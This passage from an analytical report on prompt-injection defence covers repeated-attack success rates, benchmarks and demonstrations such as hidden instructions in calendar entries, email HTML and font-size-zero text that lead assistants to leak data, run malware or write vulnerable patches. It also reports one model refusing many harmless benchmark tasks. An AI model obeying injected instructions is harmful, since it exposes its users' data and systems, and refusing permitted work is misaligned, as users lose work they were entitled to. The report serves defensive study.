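With p = 1% and n = 100, this gives 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A model that resists 99% of attacks therefore offers little protection against somebody who can keep trying. (That Opus 4.5 also reached 63% is a coincidence, since its rate for a single attempt was higher.)

For p = 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The measured figures are lower, so the attempts were not independent. Some tasks were probably easy to attack, while nearly every attack failed on others. An operator can't tell in advance which kind of task an assistant will face, and if a supplier quotes the rate for a single attempt, the operator should ask for the rate after many.

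Newer models resist fixed attacks better. Without any added defence, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacked cases in the multi-agent version of AgentDojo, while attacks on Claude Fable 5 succeeded in 1.5% of cases. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution against treating these results as evidence of general robustness, and cite a public competition in which attackers succeeded against every frontier model tested. Fable 5 also refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. These refusals could have helped keep its attack success rate low. OpenAI has said that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

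All these figures concern indirect injection. They don't measure how the same models handle a user who types the attack directly, and the jailbreak results in *The Attacker Moves Second* come from different defences and tasks.

### Attacks on real products

Benchmarks use invented mailboxes and bank accounts. Cases from real products show that an attack can work in a system people use, though not how often such attacks happen. The Decoder's article on the guide mentions two such cases and attributes them to recent studies, so they are researchers' demonstrations rather than known thefts.

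In one incident, Google's Gemini leaked data after processing a manipulated calendar entry. MAPM would have limited the damage if it had blocked the assistant from sending data out while reading an outsider's entry.

In the other case, instructions hidden in an email's formatting code (HTML) compromised ChatGPT's Deep Research, a function that gathers material and writes a report. An input filter that removes invisible text would have stopped this version, but the attacker could have put the same instructions into the visible part of a long email. Least privilege offers more lasting protection. A research assistant seldom needs the open web and the user's mailbox at the same time, and without web access it has fewer ways to pass on what it reads in the mailbox.

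Peng and colleagues list further demonstrations. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger got a Claude agent that could operate a computer to download and run malware. A sandbox could have confined the malware. In a 2026 experiment, Peng, Song and others used injections to make coding agents write software patches that worked but contained vulnerabilities. Minimising the agent's actions wouldn't help much, because writing patches is its job. A security review before anyone installs the patch would be more useful, and a record of what the agent had read could help the reviewer find the cause.

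Injections also occur outside research. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, a 2026 survey by Khodayari, Zhang and others found them on public web pages. Finding them there shows that people plant such instructions, but not whether any assistant obeyed them.

### Where the evidence agrees and conflicts

Two independent studies found that fixed tests can make a defence look far stronger than it is. In one, the success rate of attacks on Meta-SecAlign rose from 2% in fixed tests to 96% with adaptive attacks. In the other, which used different benchmarks and attacks, it rose from 28.9% to 94.0%.

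Peng and colleagues believe their result challenges the view that nobody can rely on a model to be secure, but Narisetty and colleagues argue that no amount of training can guarantee a refusal, because a model has no firm boundary between instructions and data. Both can be right, since an attack success rate of 9% is a great improvement for most users but still unacceptable for an assistant that can transfer money. Peng and colleagues recommend combining their method with filters, monitoring and least privilege.

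*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect injection, contradicts the favourable results for system designs. It tested Progent and a control similar to CaMeL on five models, and neither clearly reduced the number of successful attacks. Progent also made the agents much less useful. The only added defence that helped was Meta-SecAlign, which adaptive attackers had easily beaten. The system designs were *INFUSE*'s own adaptations for agents that work through a command line, so the result may not apply to the originals. A command line is a single tool that can do almost anything, so rules about individual tools may restrict little. An operator who buys a product "with CaMeL" or "with least privilege" therefore needs to test that version.

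The BSI's warning against relying on a single solution fits these results. Attackers can get past prompts, filters and training. A strict system design can stop a whole class of attacks, but it leaves others open and prevents the assistant from doing some useful work.

The evidence for the three baseline measures is also uneven. Structured prompts did badly against adaptive attackers unless the model had special training. The Progent tests provide better support for limiting the assistant's actions, although *INFUSE* reported a contrary result. None of these studies measured whether labels and reasoning help people notice an attack, and none tested the three measures together. An operator with limited time has good reason to begin by removing actions that the assistant doesn't need.

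## The guide among European government advice on AI security

More than two years before it published the guide, the BSI was already telling companies to restrict what a model can do. Its earlier papers, and those of its French and British counterparts, show what security agencies believe and ask for, but they provide little evidence of whether a measure works, because the agencies rely largely on other people's experiments.

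### From a warning to a catalogue

The BSI warned about indirect prompt injections on 18 July 2023. Further demonstrations had appeared online since the February 2023 research by CISPA and others, and the BSI reproduced some of the examples it described.

In its warning, the BSI traced the flaw to an ambiguity in language that LLMs have inherited, since people use text both to pass on information and to give orders. It therefore called the weakness intrinsic and knew of no reliable remedy that didn't significantly limit what the system could do. CaMeL's later results largely support this, since its security policies made it much less useful.

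The BSI also explained that users can't be expected to spot an attack, because attackers can hide instructions in text of font size zero or in the transcript of a video. A web server can recognise a chatbot's request and send it a different page from the one a person would see, so a user who checks the page finds nothing wrong.

In another of the BSI's examples, an attacker takes over an agent running in a Docker container, a common type of sandbox, then breaks out and gains full control of the computer. The BSI nevertheless recommended sandboxing, along with a risk analysis, human approval of critical actions, filters, attack tests and the fewest possible permissions. The 2025 guide also includes all of these measures.

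The BSI also suggested limiting a model to reversible actions. An email assistant could move messages to the bin but not delete them permanently, so a successful injection would take the user only a few minutes to undo. This doesn't help with sending email, because nobody can take back a price list once a supplier has read it. The BSI warned that when a person must approve actions, a manipulated chatbot may produce convincing arguments for the harmful one. Users may therefore approve an attack even if they read every request carefully.

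The BSI's broader report on generative AI appeared in May 2023, two months before the warning, and already mentioned indirect injections. It covers the technology's opportunities and risks for industry and public authorities. In the April 2024 version, Alt and colleagues added a table that matches countermeasures with risks and reorganised the text, partly to make room for later additions.

In July 2023 the BSI wrote that "no security best practices currently exist in this area". Its 2025 guide explains the problem in almost the same way, but tries to fill that gap by naming specific techniques and design patterns, suggesting a baseline and providing a checklist. The change is clearest for structured prompts. In 2023 the BSI mentioned separating instructions from information only as an idea that researchers and vendors were discussing, but the 2025 guide includes structured prompts in its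 baseline.

### Six principles shared with France

The French-German paper *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* came out three months before the BSI's guide. ANSSI's *Jointly led international publications* gives its date as 11 August 2025. ANSSI's page for the paper is dated 12 May 2026, but that date probably reflects a change to the web page.

Zero trust is an approach to security that checks every request for access, even from users and programs inside the organisation's network. ANSSI and the BSI apply it to LLM systems through six principles. The table gives a general explanation of each principle alongside the nearest measures in the guide.

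| Principle | What it means | Nearest measure in the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication and authorisation | Check who is making a request and whether they may make it | Least privilege, MAPM |
| Input and output restrictions | Control the text that enters and leaves the model | Guardrails |
| Sandboxing | Keep the model and its tools apart from other systems | Sandboxes |
| Monitoring, reporting and controlling | Watch what the system does and step in when necessary | Monitoring, user confirmation |
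| Threat intelligence | Keep track of new attacks | The advice to follow the field through one's own research |
| Awareness | Make sure that people know the risks | Staff training |

The two documents overlap heavily but serve different purposes. The joint paper is for system architects, operators and authorities in both countries, and covers poisoning and privacy attacks as well as evasion. It prescribes no specific technologies. The guide covers only evasion, in more detail, so a developer could use the paper to settle the architecture and then the guide to choose prompts, filters and design patterns. The paper's subtitle, "Foundation for Secure Agentic Systems", shows that the two agencies also had agents in mind.

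Checking identities doesn't prevent an outsider from controlling what a legitimate assistant sends. Suppose the hidden text in the supplier's email gets the assistant to send the price list. The request passes the email server's check because it comes from the company's own assistant, which has permission to send replies.

### Why the British agency rejects the SQL comparison

Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem, in which a component uses its rights on behalf of somebody who lacks them. A clerk with a key to the archive makes the same mistake by fetching a file for a visitor without asking whether the visitor may see it.

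*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* uses this idea to explain prompt injection to cyber security professionals. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote the article, which the NCSC published on 8 December 2025, four weeks after the BSI's guide. David C had noticed that many people with web security experience assumed prompt injection was a new version of SQL injection. They might then expect an equivalent of the prepared statement, but an LLM has none because it only predicts the next token from the text so far.

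Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, for example by making the program check the requester's permissions. David C calls LLMs "inherently confusable" and thinks developers may never be able to fully mitigate prompt injection. They should instead make attacks less likely and less harmful. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may be a bad use for an LLM.

The main recommendation is to constrain the system's actions with ordinary software, whose behaviour is predictable, instead of only trying to keep malicious text away from the model. David C suggests planning for the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use. When a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should therefore drop to that person's, a rule the article credits to an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista.

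In the price list example, the assistant would lose access to the employee's mailbox as soon as it opened the supplier's message, because the supplier has no right to search that mailbox. This would prevent the theft, but the legitimate task would also fail because the assistant could no longer look up the delivery address. The company would need a separate, narrower way to provide the address.

The rule helps less with another of David C's examples, a system that scores job applications. An applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve the candidate for interview. The attack can succeed even if the system has no tools or confidential data, because the applicant only wants to change the score. Removing invisible text would stop the simplest version, and a recruiter who reads the CV could catch others.

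David C is wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. The BSI had similarly said in 2023 that filters can stop known attacks but have difficulty with variations.

The NCSC article also recommends logging failed tool calls, since attackers will probably need several attempts and the early failures could reveal them. This should work well against someone who repeatedly attacks the same company's chatbot, but less well against a single email that the attacker has tested elsewhere.

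### The French advice and where the agencies differ

*Security recommendations for a generative AI system* (2024), from the French agency ANSSI, is much broader than the BSI guide. It addresses developers, administrators, IT and security managers, and users, and covers an AI system from training to daily operation. ANSSI classes prompt injections as manipulation attacks, in which malicious queries hijack a system in production. Its other two classes of attack are infection during training and theft of data or of the model.

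ANSSI's most important rule on this subject is that an AI system must not automatically carry out critical actions, such as making bank transactions, publishing content or creating user accounts with special privileges. Besides the risk of attack, ANSSI cites the fact that LLMs make things up and that their answers can vary from one run to the next. A person should therefore approve anything with serious consequences, even where no outsider can reach the system. The BSI had made the same argument in its 2023 warning.

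In its discussion of indirect prompt injection, ANSSI lists received emails and web pages as sources of uncontrolled data. It considers them more dangerous when no human validates the resulting action. It asks organisations to document and approve every connection between the AI system and other software. It doesn't say in that passage whether the flaw can be fixed.

ANSSI's smaller recommendations include limiting the length of answers, which caps how much data one reply can leak, and returning only text, without scores or other information about the model's inner workings. ANSSI aims to make it harder to extract data or copy the model, but withholding scores also makes sense for filters, because the attackers in *The Attacker Moves Second* used a filter's confidence score to improve their texts. ANSSI also recommends having a way to do the work without AI, so that an organisation can switch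 the system off during an incident.

| | BSI warning, 2023 | ANSSI, 2024 | NCSC article, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | Users and developers of LLM applications | Developers, administrators, managers and users | Cyber security professionals |
| Diagnosis | LLMs don't clearly separate data from instructions | Uncontrolled data can reach a model that is connected to other systems | An LLM is an inherently confusable deputy |
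| Main recommendation | Analyse the risk and restrict the model's actions | Have a person approve critical actions | Constrain actions with predictable software |
| Can anyone fix the flaw? | No reliable remedy known without a significant loss of function | No position in the passage on injections | Perhaps never completely |

The agencies' agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because they share a reading of the same research and work together. The BSI and ANSSI both cite the CISPA paper of February 2023, and the NCSC article refers readers to CaMeL and to the design patterns of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues. In February 2025 the BSI and the NCSC co-signed a high-level risk analysis by ANSSI, which built on guidelines that more than 20 organisations had released in November 2023. New experiments could therefore change the advice of all three agencies at once.

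Advice from outside Europe is stricter about agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, whereas the BSI's guide lets the operator decide how much risk to accept. An assistant that can search a mailbox containing unpublished prices would be hard to justify under the Australian rule.

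### What EU law will require

The BSI's guide is not legally binding, and following it doesn't prove that a system is legal. Its influence therefore depends on how many organisations choose to use it. Security news sites covered the publication in November 2025, and Deutscher Präventionstag drew attention to it again in January 2026. This coverage shows only that people have heard of the guide. Evidence of use would be, for instance, a public tender that requires the checklist or an operator's account of having worked through it.

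Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, creates a legal duty. As adopted in 2024, it requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, technical solutions must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for several kinds of attack, including "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the Act also calls adversarial examples or model evasion.

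The wording resembles the older meaning of "evasion" from image recognition. It fits the manipulated CV fairly well, because the applicant makes the model give a wrong score. An email that makes an assistant leak a document is less obviously a "mistake", but the general duty of resilience against third parties should cover it if the system is high-risk. Jailbreaks by authorised users are harder to place, since they are not clearly "unauthorised third parties".

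Most office assistants are unlikely to fall under Article 15. The Act classifies systems as high-risk by their purpose, and its high-risk uses include filtering job applications, evaluating candidates and serving as a safety component in certain regulated products. The duty falls mainly on the provider, which can include a company that builds a recruitment tool on somebody else's model and puts it into service under its own name. Many such companies are among the guide's intended readers.

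These rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). According to the trade association Leaseurope (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as the recruitment tool, and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products.

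Article 15 doesn't specify which filters or permissions are enough. The Act leaves such details largely to harmonised standards. If a provider follows one that the EU has listed in its Official Journal, authorities presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. In 2023, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to prepare standards for the Act, including one on cybersecurity.

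ETSI, a standards organisation best known for telecommunications, has already published baseline security requirements for AI as TS 104 223. The UK Government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* describes the British code as the basis for this specification, and David C aligned the NCSC's advice on prompt injection with the specification. The British code lets organisations meet its provisions in ways other than those in the implementation guide. A technical specification like TS 104 223 doesn't by itself create the legal presumption of compliance, so a provider preparing for December 2027 should check the Official Journal before relying on any standard as proof.

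### Plattner's demand for rules on agents

The BSI's guide gives most of the work to the organisations that use a model. In October 2026 the agency's president, Claudia Plattner, criticised the companies that make the models, in remarks to the magazine Der Spiegel reported by Unternehmen-Heute's *BSI kritisiert KI-Anbieter für laxen Umgang mit IT-Sicherheit*. She said that they give far too little attention to the security of their systems and lack the commitment to prevent problems, and that this applies to all the large providers in the United States and China.

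Plattner was responding to a series of security incidents involving uncontrolled AI agents. Plattner wants manufacturers to prevent attacks by their systems more effectively or answer for the consequences, and has raised the possibility of legal liability. Plattner considers voluntary commitments and promises to be more careful insufficient, and doubts that the usual political instruments will be enough. The rules Plattner wants would be based on technical questions about each agent: what kind of AI it is, who owns it, who gave it its task and what it may do. An oversight body would also have to check that companies follow the rules.

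Plattner mainly discusses agents that attack others, whereas the guide is about protecting a system from attack. Both problems arise when a prompt injection makes a company's agent attack somebody else. Knowing who owns the agent would help the victim find out whom to hold responsible, and strictly limiting what the agent may do could prevent some of the damage. But an agent with a known owner and a legitimate task can still read a stranger's email and follow the instructions in it.
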